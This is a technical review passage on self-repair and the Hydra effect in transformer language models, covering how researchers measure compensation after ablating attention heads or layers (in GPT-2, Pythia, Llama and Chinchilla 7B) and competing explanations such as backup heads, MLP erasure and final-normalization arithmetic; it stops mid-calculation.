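# Self-repair and the Hydra effect in multi-billion-parameter language models

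## How compensation for a removed component is measured

Self-repair is the partial recovery of a large language model's answer after a researcher disables one of the parts that produced it. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) introduces its measure with the example of an attention head, one of the many small units inside such a model, that adds 0.5 to the score of the correct next word. Disabling the head should lower the score by 0.5, but the score falls by only 0.2. Other parts of the network, or possibly the disabling procedure itself, made up the other 0.3.

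The gap is a practical problem because disabling parts one at a time is a standard way to find out what each does. Researchers normally read a small fall in the score as evidence that the part mattered little, but that inference is unsafe if the rest of the network makes up for the loss. The risk of error depends on the size of the gap, which research groups have measured in different ways.

### A prediction as a sum

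All the models in question are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represent each token as a vector, and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains a set of attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to the current one, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network of neurons that processes one token's vector at a time. Each of these components adds its output to the vector it reads rather than overwriting it, and the running total is called the residual stream. GPT-2 Small, an early and much-studied OpenAI model, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so 144 heads and 12 MLPs add to the residual stream.

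At the end of the stack the model rescales the residual stream, a step called final normalization, and compares the result with one fixed direction for each token in its vocabulary. Each comparison yields a logit, the token's score before a last function turns all the scores into probabilities. Leaving constants aside,

logit of token t = (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ) · uₜ / σ

Here c₁ to cₙ are the outputs of the components (counting the token's starting vector as one of them), uₜ is the direction for token t, and σ measures the size of the total. In RMSNorm, the variant in the Llama and Chinchilla models, σ is the square root of the average squared entry. LayerNorm, the variant in GPT-2, subtracts the average entry first. If σ is held fixed, the logit is a sum of one term per component. The term cᵢ · uₜ / σ is the amount that component i itself adds to the logit of token t, called its direct contribution.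 The 0.5 in the opening example is a direct contribution.

A logit is meaningful only relative to other logits, because adding the same number to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. Some researchers therefore centre the logits by subtracting their average over the whole vocabulary. Others use the logit difference, which is the correct answer's logit minus that of a specific wrong answer.

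The logit difference suits tasks with two obvious candidates for the next word. The most common such task in this literature is indirect object identification (IOI). The model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary", the name that appears only once. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Over more than 100,000 examples, GPT-2 Small gave the correct name a logit 3.56 higher on average than the repeated one, or odds of about 35 to 1, and it preferred the correct name 99.3% of the time. Its average probability for the correct name was only 49%, because words other than the two names can also come next. The logit difference compares only the two names. Wang and colleagues first reported backup heads on this task. These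 heads contribute little to predicting the correct name until researchers knock out the heads that normally do so.

### What goes in the component's place

Researchers ablate a component by replacing its output while the model runs. Later components still need a vector as input, and *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) notes that a transformer has no null value to give them, so researchers have to choose the replacement.

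Zero ablation replaces a component's output with a vector of zeros. This can disrupt later components, which may rely on a head adding roughly the same vector on every prompt. Wang and colleagues suspected this was why zero ablation gave them noisy results. They used mean ablation instead, which replaces the component's output with its average over a reference set of prompts and so removes only what varies between prompts. Their reference set kept the IOI templates but replaced the two names, one of which was repeated, with three unrelated names. The averages therefore preserved the grammar but not the information about which name was repeated.

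Resample ablation replaces the component's output with the output it produced on another prompt. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) prefers mean and resample ablation to zero ablation because both keep the network closer to its usual range of activations. A single replacement prompt can give an erratic result, and McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) averaged over 15 of them in *The Hydra Effect*. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, look for the constant replacement that damages the model's performance least. A common precaution is to repeat the main experiment with a different replacement, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) does with zeros and means.

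A paper would describe any of these choices as "ablating the head", but they remove different amounts. Suppose the head from the opening example adds 0.5 to the word's score on this prompt and 0.4 on average. Zero ablation then removes 0.5, while mean ablation removes only 0.1. Resampling removes 0.6 if the replacement output comes from a prompt where the head lowers the same word's score by 0.1.

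*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) uses pairs of prompts with opposite correct answers to assign a dose to each possible replacement value. The dose is +1 for the component's normal activation, −1 for its activation on the opposite prompt, and 0 for the midpoint between them. If v is the replacement, m the midpoint and Δ the opposite activation minus the normal one, the dose is 2(m − v)/Δ. Consider a neuron with activation 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false counterpart. Replacing the activation with 2 gives a dose of 0, which removes the neuron's signal about truth. Replacing it with zero gives a dose of −2, so someone who zeroes the neuron to delete its signal instead reverses it and doubles its strength. Researchers usually don't choose the dose, which depends on the data and differs from one pair of prompts to the next.

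The choice between zeros and resampled outputs as replacements can change the result substantially. *Through the Looking Glass* reports an experiment that kept only the components of one identified circuit and replaced the outputs of all the others. The model's prediction survived in 33% of cases with zeros and in 3% with resampled outputs. The 33% figure is less informative because zeroing everything outside the circuit also removes the components that had been lowering the answer's score.

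### Direct effect and total effect

Once a component has a replacement output, the loss can be read at two places. McGrath and colleagues borrow the vocabulary of causal inference for them:

direct effect = score with the component replaced and all later components held at their original outputs − original score

total effect = score with the component replaced and all later components free to respond − original score

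*Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong et al., 2023) describes a simple way to measure a head's direct effect. After the model has run to the end, one subtracts the head's output from the final residual stream and adds the replacement output, so the change affects no later component. To measure the total effect, one makes the replacement at the head's own position in the model and reruns the later layers on the altered stream.

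Both numbers are negative when the component was helping. Positive losses are easier to follow, and Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, supply a convenient notation for them:

D (deficit) = the ablated component's direct contribution before ablation − its direct contribution after

H (harm) = the answer's score before ablation − the score after

Under zero ablation the component contributes nothing afterwards, so D is simply its original direct contribution.

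McGrath and colleagues found that H was smaller than D for most prompts and layers of Chinchilla 7B, a Google DeepMind model with 7 billion parameters. They had reasoned that H should be at least as large as D. Ablating a component removes its direct contribution to the answer, which alone has an effect of D. It also removes information that later components may need, which should reduce their contributions too.

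The expectation assumes that later components, on balance, use the missing output to support the answer. McGrath and colleagues use a toy network to show how this assumption can fail. Let the output be y = x + f, where x is the output of the component to be removed, u is its normal value, and f is the response of everything later. If f is always −x, the later part cancels whatever the component writes, so y is 0 both before and after x is removed. If instead f is 0 when x has its normal value and u when x is removed, y is u in both cases. Removing x has no total effect in either network. But in the first network the component's contribution never reached the output, while in the second it was the whole output and the later part replaced it after removal.

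### Self-repair as D − H

The sum in the residual stream makes it possible to say exactly where a gap between D and H comes from. Ablation changes the removed component's own term by −D. Components that run before it cannot respond, because nothing flows backwards through the layers. That leaves the terms of the later components, and the divisor σ, which depends on the whole total. So

−H = −D + changes in the later components' direct contributions + effect of the change in σ

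and therefore

D − H = changes in the later components' direct contributions + effect of the change in σ

Self-repair, also called compensation, is D − H. The repair fraction is self-repair divided by D. In the opening example, D is 0.5 and H is 0.2, so self-repair is 0.3 logits and the repair fraction is 60%.

D records only what a component writes directly towards the answer. An early head that detects the duplicated name in an IOI sentence and passes this information to later heads may have a direct contribution close to zero and still be essential. If other heads started passing on the same information after its removal, the harm would shrink, but with D near zero the repair fraction would not measure this meaningfully. Rushing and Nanda acknowledge that their work covers only the repair of direct effects and leaves other kinds of repair open. Ahmad and colleagues argue that reading direct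 contributions becomes less reliable the further a component is from the output, and that this is why every compensating component found so far is in a late layer. They instead measure the total effect of each later unit in a model whose earlier unit they have already altered.

### Three versions of the measure

The main studies all compute some form of D and H, under different names and with different choices about what goes into them.

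| Study | What they remove | Replacement | Score | Change in final normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McGrath and colleagues | One whole attention or MLP layer | Outputs on 15 other prompts from the same data set | Centred logit of the model's most likely token | No term of its own |
| Rushing and Nanda | One attention head | Output on unrelated text | Centred logit of the token that really comes next | Part of the repair total |
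| Gupta and colleagues | A group of attention heads | Zeros | Logit difference between the two names | Part of the repair total, as a separate term |

McGrath and colleagues used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For each ablated layer, they summed the changes in direct contribution of all later layers and called the total the compensatory effect. This corresponds to D − H without the σ term, because they held the normalization factor fixed when reading each layer's contribution. Rushing and Nanda defined self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. Both changes are negative for a helpful head, so this equals (−H) − (−D), or D − H. They measured it on ordinary text from The Pile, a large training dataset, where the correct token may not be the one the model favours. Gupta and colleagues ablated up to several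 hundred heads at once on IOI prompts. They took D to be the sum of the direct contributions of all the ablated heads and divided the repair among several sources.

The number of components removed at once affects what can count as compensation. A head in layer 20 may compensate for the ablation of a head in layer 18, but if both are ablated together, the layer 20 head's contribution is part of D and the head cannot compensate. Repair fractions for single heads and for large groups are therefore not interchangeable.

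Measured compensation also depends on the choice of score. Suppose a later head responds to an ablation by raising the logits of "Mary" and "John" by 0.3 each. The centred logit of "Mary" rises by nearly 0.3, which counts as repair. The logit difference does not change, since the model is no better at telling the two names apart. If the head instead lowers "John" and leaves "Mary" alone, the logit difference rises while the centred logit of "Mary" barely changes.

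Most studies measure direct contributions with σ held at its value in the intact run. This makes the contributions add up, but it only approximates the true direct effect, because replacing one component's output also changes the size of the total and therefore σ. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) compared the approximation with the true effect for every attention head in GPT-2 Small on 1,000 sequences of text and found an average error of about 49% of the true effect, with an interval from 30% to 66%. Rushing and Nanda calculate D at the original σ but take H from the model's actual output, so D − H includes any effect of the change in σ on the logit. Some of what they call self-repair thus requires no response from any later head or MLP layer. Gupta and colleagues keep this part visible by giving it a separate term.

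Papers also define "direct" differently. Wang and colleagues traced the direct influence of a head along all paths that avoid other attention heads, including paths through MLP layers. If a later MLP layer changes its output when a head is removed, that change is part of the direct effect in their scheme but part of the repair in the other three.

### Repair below zero and above 100%

D − H can be negative or greater than D. If removing the head with a direct contribution of 0.5 logits lowers the score by 0.7, self-repair is −0.2 logits. The later components did worse without the head than with it, as one would have expected from ablations in general. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage. For example, Gupta and colleagues removed heads with a direct contribution of 0.851 logits from a model with 12 billion parameters and prevented selected later heads from compensating by forcing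 them to keep their original outputs. The score fell by 1.018 logits.

Whether a negative D − H means breakage depends on the sign of D, which is itself negative for heads that lower the score of the correct answer. If such a head has a D of −0.5 and removing it raises the score by only 0.2, then H is −0.2 and D − H is −0.3. The network has still offset 60% of the 0.5 increase that removing the head would otherwise have caused.

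Repair exceeds 100% when the answer's score is higher after the ablation than before it. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, Gupta and colleagues removed heads with a combined direct contribution of 0.797 logits, and the harm was −0.067. Self-repair was thus 0.864 logits, or about 108% of the deficit. The later components changed by more than the loss, but D − H does not measure whether those changes had anything to do with restoring the original computation.

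The repair fraction is also unstable when D is small. A prompt with a deficit of 1.0 and a harm of 0.5 has a repair fraction of 50%, while one with a deficit of 0.01 and a harm of −0.19 has a repair fraction of 2,000%. Their average, 1,025%, describes neither prompt. Gupta and colleagues average D and H over all prompts before dividing, which gives 69% here. Rushing and Nanda had this problem when expressing the normalization's share of repair as a percentage. They kept only the 2% of tokens on which a head's direct effect was largest and capped each token's percentage between 0 and 100. Capping limits extreme values but introduces bias. If a head has fractions of +40% on half its tokens and −40% on the other half, its average repair is zero, but capping raises that to 20%. Rushing and Nanda describe their figure as directional rather than precise, which seems right. Averages in logits, reported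 alongside D, are safer to compare.

### What could fill the gap

Even a carefully measured value of D − H doesn't show what caused the compensation. A later head adds 0.3 to the total whether its contribution rises from 0.1 to 0.4 or from −0.4 to −0.1. Rushing and Nanda give an example of the second kind, in which an early component adds x to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7x. This partial cancelling is called erasure. Zeroing the early component may also stop the erasure, in which case the logit falls by only 0.3x. The deficit is then x and the repair is 0.7x, although no component has begun to promote the answer.

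Researchers have proposed three explanations for the repair, and more than one may hold in the same model. The first is that later components take over the removed component's work, as in the Hydra effect, McGrath and colleagues' name for cases where a later attention layer contributes more after an earlier one is removed. The second is that much of the repair comes from the ablation itself, which changes σ and puts the network into states that ordinary text may never produce. The third is that some later components already lowered the answer's score in the intact model, and lower it less once the signal they respond to has weakened.

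## The view that later layers take over the lost work

### Backup heads in GPT-2 Small

Wang and colleagues found the first backup heads while checking for anything they had overlooked. They had traced GPT-2 Small's answers on IOI sentences back to three attention heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, which they called name mover heads. The first number is the layer and the second is the head within that layer, both counted from 0. At the last word of the prompt, these heads attend mainly to the correct name, with an average attention weight of 0.59, and copy it into the prediction. Wang and colleagues also calculated what each head's output would be if it attended only to a single name. That name was among the top five tokens in more than 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

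The circuit had several heads of each kind, so there could have been more name movers than these three. To find out, Wang and colleagues ablated all three at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%, from 3.56 to about 3.4, although the model should have lost most of its ability to tell the names apart. When they measured the direct influence of the other heads again, heads that had contributed slightly to the correct answer in the intact model had become the main contributors.

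Wang and colleagues named eight of these heads backup name movers. Four behave much like the original name movers. Two attend equally to both names and copy both, one mostly copies the repeated name (the wrong answer), and one attends to the second mention of the repeated name. Wang and colleagues chose the eight for their influence after the ablation, whether or not that influence had grown. Two of the eight, heads 9.0 and 9.7, are in the same layer as two of the ablated heads and in an earlier layer than the third. Information flows only to later layers, so the ablation cannot have changed the output of these two heads, and only the other six can be evidence of a takeover.

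Some of the recovery behind the 5% figure also came from changes in two heads, 10.7 and 11.10, which lower the correct name's score in the intact model. After the ablation, they lowered it less, and 10.7 began to raise it. Wang and colleagues do not say how much of the recovery came from these changes.

A takeover is still mechanically plausible because the ablation leaves most of the circuit in place. "Mary" is still in the prompt, and heads in layers 7 and 8 still write the signal that steers attention away from the repeated name. A head in layer 10 or 11 that can copy names therefore still receives the inputs required to do so.

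### Ablating every layer of Chinchilla 7B

Wang and colleagues did not know whether the effect existed outside their one small model and one task. McGrath and colleagues found it in a far larger model, Chinchilla 7B, as it completed factual statements. The model has 32 blocks, each with an attention layer and an MLP layer. For every prompt, they ran the intact model and measured how much each layer contributed directly to the logit of the most likely next token. Then they resample-ablated one layer at the last token of the prompt, let the rest of the model run, and measured the contribution of every later layer again. They repeated this for every attention and MLP layer.

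The ablated layer's own contribution fell to about zero, as it should, when averaged over the 15 replacement prompts, although single replacements gave widely varying results. Averaging the effects of 15 ablations differs from mean ablation, which runs the model once with the layer's output replaced by an average. The model produces each resampled output on some prompt, whereas an average of many outputs may resemble none of them.

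In the examples they show in detail, McGrath and colleagues ablated an attention layer with a large direct contribution, such as layer 18. Attention layer 20 then contributed substantially more to the answer than it had in the intact model, while the other later attention layers barely changed. This increase in one layer, in the direction that restored the answer, is the study's best evidence for a takeover, because general disruption would probably have affected many layers at once.

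McGrath and colleagues call these examples largely anecdotal and leave open what layer 20 replaces. Layer 18 may supply information to later layers as well as raise the answer's logit, but the readings measure only the logit. Testing whether layer 20 also restores that information when layer 18 is ablated would require ablating several layers in combination.

### The prompts

The paper appears to be slightly wrong in describing its 1,209 prompts as the Counterfact dataset and in crediting that dataset to Wang and colleagues. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced CounterFact in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* to test ROME, their method for editing single facts in a model. The full dataset has 21,919 records, according to *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), so 1,209 prompts can't be all of it.

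Meng and colleagues also assembled a smaller set of prompts from CounterFact facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, and used it to trace where the model recalls facts. Their paper gives its size as 1,000, and the Bau Lab released it as a separate file named "known_1000". However, *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (2024) reports 1,209 known samples for the tracing work, the same number as in the Chinchilla study, so McGrath and colleagues very probably used this smaller set.

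The prompts test facts that GPT-2 XL already gets right with 1.5 billion parameters, about a fifth as many as Chinchilla 7B. Several layers of the larger model may well be able to supply such easy answers. A takeover would then be more likely on these prompts than on harder ones or on ordinary text, so the results might not extend to those cases. McGrath and colleagues list the effect's prevalence across the whole training distribution as an open question.

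The tracing work also suggests how a later attention layer could take over lost work. Meng and colleagues added noise to the words naming the subject, such as "The Space Needle", which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. They then restored the original values one place at a time. Restoring a run of MLP layers at the last word of the subject recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention layers. Attention was more important at the last word of the prompt. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the model look up facts at the subject, and that attention in later layers copies the result to the end of the prompt.

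McGrath and colleagues replaced a layer's output only at the end of the prompt. If Chinchilla 7B works the way Meng and colleagues describe, ablating attention layer 18 stops that layer from copying information from the subject to the end of the prompt, but layer 20 can still read the information at the subject. Neither study tested this, but the IOI case is similar, because "Mary" remains available to the backup heads.

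### How closely compensation follows the loss

After the examples, McGrath and colleagues analyzed all 1,209 prompts. For each ablated layer, they fitted a straight line relating its direct effect on each prompt to the total compensation from later layers on that prompt. The fit was good only for layers in the middle of the model. Ablating an early layer did a lot of damage, but early layers have almost no direct effect, so there was little to compensate for. Very late layers do have a direct effect, but few layers come after them to compensate.

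The fit was closest at layer 23, where the line explained 92% of the variance. Explained variance measures how predictable the compensation is across prompts, not how large it is. If later layers always restored exactly a tenth of the loss, the line would explain 100% of the variance, but the repair fraction would be only 10%.

The size of the compensation depends on the slope of the line, which was below one at every layer past layer 13. Ablating these layers therefore still lowered the answer's score, though by much less than their direct contributions. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, McGrath and colleagues estimate that the later layers restored about 70% of the loss. Removing a layer that adds 1 logit to the answer would then lower the answer's score by only about 0.3 logits.

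These results make the compensation hard to dismiss as noise, because it grows with the size of the loss across individual prompts. It is also hard to attribute to the final normalization, because the sum of later contributions excludes it. But that sum combines attention and MLP layers, which respond differently.

### The shift from attention to MLP erasure

In the intact model, late MLP layers often lower the logit of the token the model is about to predict. When McGrath and colleagues ablated an attention layer that promoted this token, the later MLP layers' contributions kept the same pattern across layers but became smaller. These layers had been erasing part of what the attention layer wrote, and they erased less once it was removed, so their erasure must have been at least partly a response to that layer. Weaker erasure restores part of the logit even though no other component has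 started to promote the token.

The balance between the two responses depends on which layer is ablated. When McGrath and colleagues ablated earlier layers, changes in later attention layers accounted for a considerably larger share of the compensation. By layer 22, the MLP response tracked the loss much more closely than the attention response did, and at layer 23 almost all of the response came from MLP layers erasing less.

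The paper attributes the 92% at layer 23 to the Hydra effect, but attention did very little of the compensating at that layer. The figure is good evidence that compensation is systematic, but not that later layers take over the lost work. The 70% estimate also combines both responses, so a takeover by attention accounts for only part of it. The evidence for a takeover comes mainly from ablations of earlier layers, such as layer 18.

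McGrath and colleagues also argue that individual neurons in an erasing MLP layer may have no clear interpretation in terms of the words in the prompt, because the layer responds to the prediction the model has built up so far. They add that reading off what an earlier layer writes can mislead if a later MLP layer reliably removes part of it.

### Ablating whole attention layers

McGrath and colleagues removed one whole attention layer at a time, a much cruder intervention than removing a single head. A layer's direct contribution is the sum of its heads' contributions. A layer that adds 1 logit may contain heads that together add 1.5 and others that subtract 0.5, and ablating the layer removes both groups, along with any heads doing something unrelated. Removing this much may trigger responses that removing one head would not.

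Studying whole layers also doesn't show which components within them compensate. Layer 20 contributes more after layer 18 is removed, but the extra contribution could come from one head or from many. McGrath and colleagues did not determine whether the same heads compensate on different prompts, or what in the residual stream they respond to. They admit that the name "Hydra" is loose, since sometimes only one head grows in importance and the model still performs worse than before.

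Wang and colleagues identified individual heads, but only on one task in a small model, and they ablated three heads together. Rushing and Nanda later removed single heads from Pythia, Llama and other models on ordinary text and still found repair, though it was incomplete and varied widely from token to token.

### Dropout and natural dropout

If later layers can take over the lost work, they may have learned to do so through dropout, as Wang and colleagues suspected. Dropout is a training technique that sets randomly chosen values inside the network to zero at each step. A network trained this way can't depend on any one part, so it would naturally develop spare parts.

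Google DeepMind trained Chinchilla 7B without dropout, stochastic depth or layer dropout (the last two skip whole layers at random), yet the model still showed the Hydra effect. McGrath and colleagues say that this disproves the dropout explanation. It does disprove the claim that compensation requires dropout, but dropout may still have strengthened the backup heads in GPT-2 Small. Testing that would require two otherwise identical models, one trained with dropout and one without.

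The result makes the effect more puzzling. Nobody removes layers from a language model in normal use, so parameters that protect against their removal look wasted. McGrath and colleagues suggest a possible explanation, which they call natural dropout. Parameter updates during training may sometimes break a component. If this happened often enough, a network whose other parts could compensate would do better during training, even though the protection has no use afterwards. They stress that this is a conjecture and do not report observing components break during training or backups form in response. They also mention superposition (the packing of many features into shared directions) as an alternative explanation.

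A passing remark by Wang and colleagues may explain more than either kind of dropout does. They think training is unlikely to produce components that duplicate each other on all text, but more likely to produce components that overlap on a narrow slice of it. Two heads might do different jobs across the training data and still both be able to copy a name at the end of an IOI sentence. If so, backup heads could appear without training rewarding robustness. A backup head would have its own job on other text, but a researcher who looked only at IOI sentences would see it as a spare.

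Recent work on damaged inputs provides indirect evidence on this question. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) trained small transformers without MLP layers on correct arithmetic sequences such as "2, 4, 6, 8", then corrupted between 10% and 90% of the numbers in test sequences. Their ten-layer model still predicted the next number correctly about half the time when 40% of the numbers were corrupted. A model can therefore tolerate damage without having been trained on it, which weakens the intuition behind both dropout explanations.

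The comparison with ablation is limited because the redundancy in Garg and Beck's tests is in the input, whereas the Hydra effect concerns damage to the network itself. Their test sequences are 40 to 140 numbers long and follow one rule throughout, so the rule often remains readable after some numbers are lost. Garg and Beck therefore treat their problem and the Hydra effect as related but distinct.

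In one experiment, they combined the two kinds of damage by removing four, six or all eight heads from a single layer of their small model while it processed corrupted sequences. Accuracy stayed close to its level with the heads in place, which is compatible with other layers taking over the lost work. But the result is an average over layers, which could hide one layer that matters a lot, and accuracy can stay the same while the score of the correct answer drops.

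Further training on corrupted sequences raised the tolerated corruption from 40% to 90%, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean ones. The ability therefore did not depend on exposure to damage, but exposure greatly strengthened it. Dropout could have strengthened it in GPT-2 Small in the same way, though no one has shown that it did.

### The iterative inference hypothesis

Rushing and Nanda discuss a more general explanation, in which compensation is a side effect of how transformers build up their predictions. Under the iterative inference hypothesis, the residual stream holds a provisional guess at the next token, and each layer reduces the error that earlier layers have left. Rushing and Nanda trace related ideas to Greff and colleagues (2017) and Jastrzębski and colleagues (2018). The hypothesis also fits the common observation that one can read a fairly accurate prediction from the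 residual stream several layers before the end.

A simple calculation shows why repair would follow. Suppose that ablating a layer costs the answer D logits, and that each later layer closes a fraction α of whatever gap remains. After n later layers,

H = D × (1 − α)ⁿ

If each later layer closes a fifth of the remaining gap, 80% of the original gap is left after one layer and about 33% after five, for a repair fraction of about 67%. No layer has to detect that anything is missing, because each applies the same rule as in the intact model and contributes more when the gap is larger.

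In the Chinchilla examples, attention layer 20 responded and the other attention layers hardly changed, which doesn't match this version, where every later layer would contribute a share of the repair. Rushing and Nanda describe a version that fits better. An early component writes a signal that a certain task, such as moving a name, needs doing. The first later head able to do the task reads the signal, does the task, and probably writes a second signal that it is complete. Ablating that head removes the second signal but leaves the first, so the next capable head does the task.

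A head that writes a completion signal should contribute less if it receives its own output as input. Rushing and Nanda tested this by recording a head's output, adding it to the residual stream just before that head, and running the model again. In GPT-2 Medium, adding three times the output of head 1 in layer 21 reduced the head's direct contribution in proportion to the amount added. They call such heads self-repressing.

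They also found self-reinforcing heads, which contribute more after the same treatment, and heads that combine the two behaviours. The hypothesis does not obviously explain self-reinforcing heads. Some self-repression also has a simpler possible explanation. GPT-2 normalizes the residual stream before each attention layer, so adding a large vector shrinks everything else that the head reads. A head could weaken for that reason alone, without any signal that its task is complete.

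The backup name movers provide more direct evidence. On a wider range of text, Rushing and Nanda saw these heads move names in undamaged models, so moving names is part of their normal work. When they gave the backup heads the residual stream that the original name movers read, the backup heads began to move names. Evidently the backup heads respond to the same signal as the name movers, and something written to the residual stream between the two sets of heads normally suppresses them on IOI sentences.

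Rushing and Nanda point out that skipping the intermediate layers in this way amounts to zero-ablating every attention head and MLP layer between the two points. Because the experiment removes other components along with the name movers, it can't show that the name movers suppress the backup heads. In the original ablation, however, Wang and colleagues removed only the three name movers, and the backup heads became more active. Together, the two experiments make a fairly strong case for suppression by the name movers in this one task.

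### Work that later layers do not take over

Rushing and Nanda acknowledge that much of the evidence is against the view that later layers take over the lost work. They report anecdotally that later components don't seem to compensate for the loss of previous-token heads or induction heads. A previous-token head copies information about each token to the one after it. An induction head uses that information to continue a repeated pattern, predicting B after A if B followed A earlier in the text. Rushing and Nanda suggest that these tasks may be so basic that the model keeps dedicated heads for them on every prompt. The anecdote is hard to assess without measurements, particularly for previous-token heads, because they mainly supply information to other heads and D − H is a poor guide to the repair of such heads.

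The large damage from ablating early layers of Chinchilla 7B supports the same conclusion, because it shows that later layers could not make up for everything those layers supply.

Some tasks also depend on a chain of specialized heads that could not easily be copied at many depths. Rushing and Nanda's example is the four S-inhibition heads of the IOI circuit, in layers 7 and 8 of GPT-2 Small. These heads read information about the repeated name and steer the name movers away from it with two signals, one about which name is repeated and one about where it first appeared.

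Wang and colleagues tested the signals by replacing the outputs of all four heads with outputs from altered sentences. When they reversed both signals, the average logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16. The model now preferred the wrong name almost as strongly as it had preferred the right one, although the prompt itself was unchanged and several layers remained in which to correct the error. A false signal is harsher than a missing one, so this is not a fair comparison with the 5% loss from ablating the name movers. But Wang and colleagues found that a simple formula described the six combinations they tried with a mean error of about 7% of the original logit difference:

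logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position signal + 0.99 × name signal

Each signal counts as 1 when intact and −1 when reversed, and an unrelated name counts as 0. With both signals at 0, the formula gives a logit difference of 0. This result is an extrapolation, because the experiments did not include a neutral position signal, but it suggests that GPT-2 Small could not choose between the two names without the S-inhibition signals. Later heads can evidently take over copying a name far more easily than the earlier work of determining which name to copy.

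## The view that much of the repair is a by-product of ablation

Rushing and Nanda removed single attention heads while language models processed ordinary text, and found repair in places where no later component was left to do it. For part of the effect, they therefore dropped their initial assumption that the models had learned to repair themselves.

### Removing single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda resample-ablated each model's heads one at a time, on up to 1 million tokens of The Pile. Most heads contribute little on most tokens, so an average over all the text would mostly reflect noise. They therefore averaged each head's repair over the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest, which is up to 20,000 tokens per head.

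The models they name are GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium (about 124 million and 355 million parameters), Pythia-160M, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1B and Llama-7B. Only Llama-7B is well above a billion parameters, and they tested it on fewer tokens than the others. The study therefore gives much better evidence about small models than about models with several billion parameters.

Many heads in the later layers of these models were repaired. Ablating one of them typically lowered the correct token's logit noticeably, but by less than the head's direct effect. The amount of repair varied so much between heads that Rushing and Nanda reject simple rules such as "late heads are always 70% repaired".

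Repair varied at least as much between tokens. Rushing and Nanda chose four heads in Pythia-410M and plotted the effect of ablating each on 5,000 individual tokens. On average, the model repaired the loss of two of them, head 11 in layer 22 and head 6 in layer 20. But on individual tokens the repair was often much smaller or much larger than the head's direct effect. When it was larger, the model did better on that token without the head.

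The other two heads showed no clear relation between the direct effect and the change in the logit. This was unsurprising for heads with small direct effects, but head 14 in layer 20 had large ones. Rushing and Nanda suggest that this head may be almost fully repaired. If the rest of the network restored nearly all of the head's contribution, the logit would barely change whether that contribution was 0.2 or 2.

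Rushing and Nanda had expected cleaner results. Direct and total effects were also poorly correlated in most layers of Chinchilla 7B, but they had suspected this was because removing whole layers was too drastic. The correlation was still poor when they removed one head at a time.

Some of the scatter may come from the method. McGrath and colleagues averaged over 15 replacement outputs, whereas Rushing and Nanda appear to have used one per token. Their token plots also show the head's original direct effect, not the change in it, so a replacement output that happens to favour the correct token adds to the spread. Even so, a component that reliably stood in for a missing head should produce less scatter. Rushing and Nanda conclude that repair probably has several causes, and one of them is the arithmetic of the final normalization.

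### How final normalization produces repair

In the Pythia models, the attention heads and the MLP layer in each block work in parallel on the same input, so a head in the last block has no attention or MLP layer after it, only the final normalization. Rushing and Nanda still found self-repair for some heads in the last block of Pythia-1B.

The cause is the divisor in the formula for a logit. Let S be its value in the intact model (σ in the earlier notation) and S′ its value after the ablation. Let r be the final residual stream, u the direction for the correct token and Δh the change in the head's output. Leaving constants aside,

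logit before = r · u / S

logit after = (r + Δh) · u / S′ = (S/S′) × (logit before + ΔDE)

Here ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect, calculated with the original divisor. Subtracting the first line from the second gives the equation that Rushing and Nanda derive:

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

If the ablation makes the residual stream smaller, S/S′ is greater than 1, so the first term amplifies the original logit. The second term is the expected loss, also slightly amplified.

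Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.02 × 10, or +0.20, and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5), or −0.51. The logit therefore falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. The self-repair is 0.19 logits, or 38% of the head's direct effect, even though no component has changed its output in response to the ablation.

When the replacement has no direct effect of its own, ΔDE is −D and the equation simplifies to

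self-repair = (S/S′ − 1) × (logit − D)

Repair of this kind is therefore proportional to the part of the logit that the head did not supply. With the same head and the same ratio, a token with a logit of 15 gets 0.29 logits of repair and a token with a logit of 2 gets 0.03. This would explain some of the scatter between tokens, because two tokens can receive the same direct effect from a head but have very different logits.

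The same arithmetic can produce repair of more than 100%. If S/S′ is 1.05, the correct token's logit is 10 and the head contributes 0.4 to it, the two terms are +0.50 and −0.42. Removing the head then raises the logit by 0.08. Rushing and Nanda saw such increases when they zero-ablated a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, where only the normalization could have caused them.

Dividing by a smaller number scales up every centred logit by the same factor. The model becomes more confident in its ranking of the tokens, but the ranking stays as the removal of the head left it. In this simple case the network has recovered no information about the answer, so "repair" overstates the effect.

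The effect also depends on how researchers score the answer. A ratio of 1.02 adds 0.2 to a centred logit of 10, but only about 0.07 to a logit difference of 3.56, GPT-2 Small's average on IOI sentences. Studies that use logit differences should therefore tend to find less repair from normalization.

### Why removing a head shrinks the residual stream

The divisor is proportional to the length of the residual stream vector (after centring, in models that use LayerNorm). Removing a head shortens this vector, and Rushing and Nanda tentatively suggest that this happens because the outputs of different components tend to point in similar directions. A head whose output points in a similar direction to the rest of the stream adds to the vector's length.

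A small example shows how much agreement this requires. Suppose the rest of the stream has length 10 and the head's output has length 1, with a cosine of 0.2 between them (they point only slightly the same way). The length of the total is

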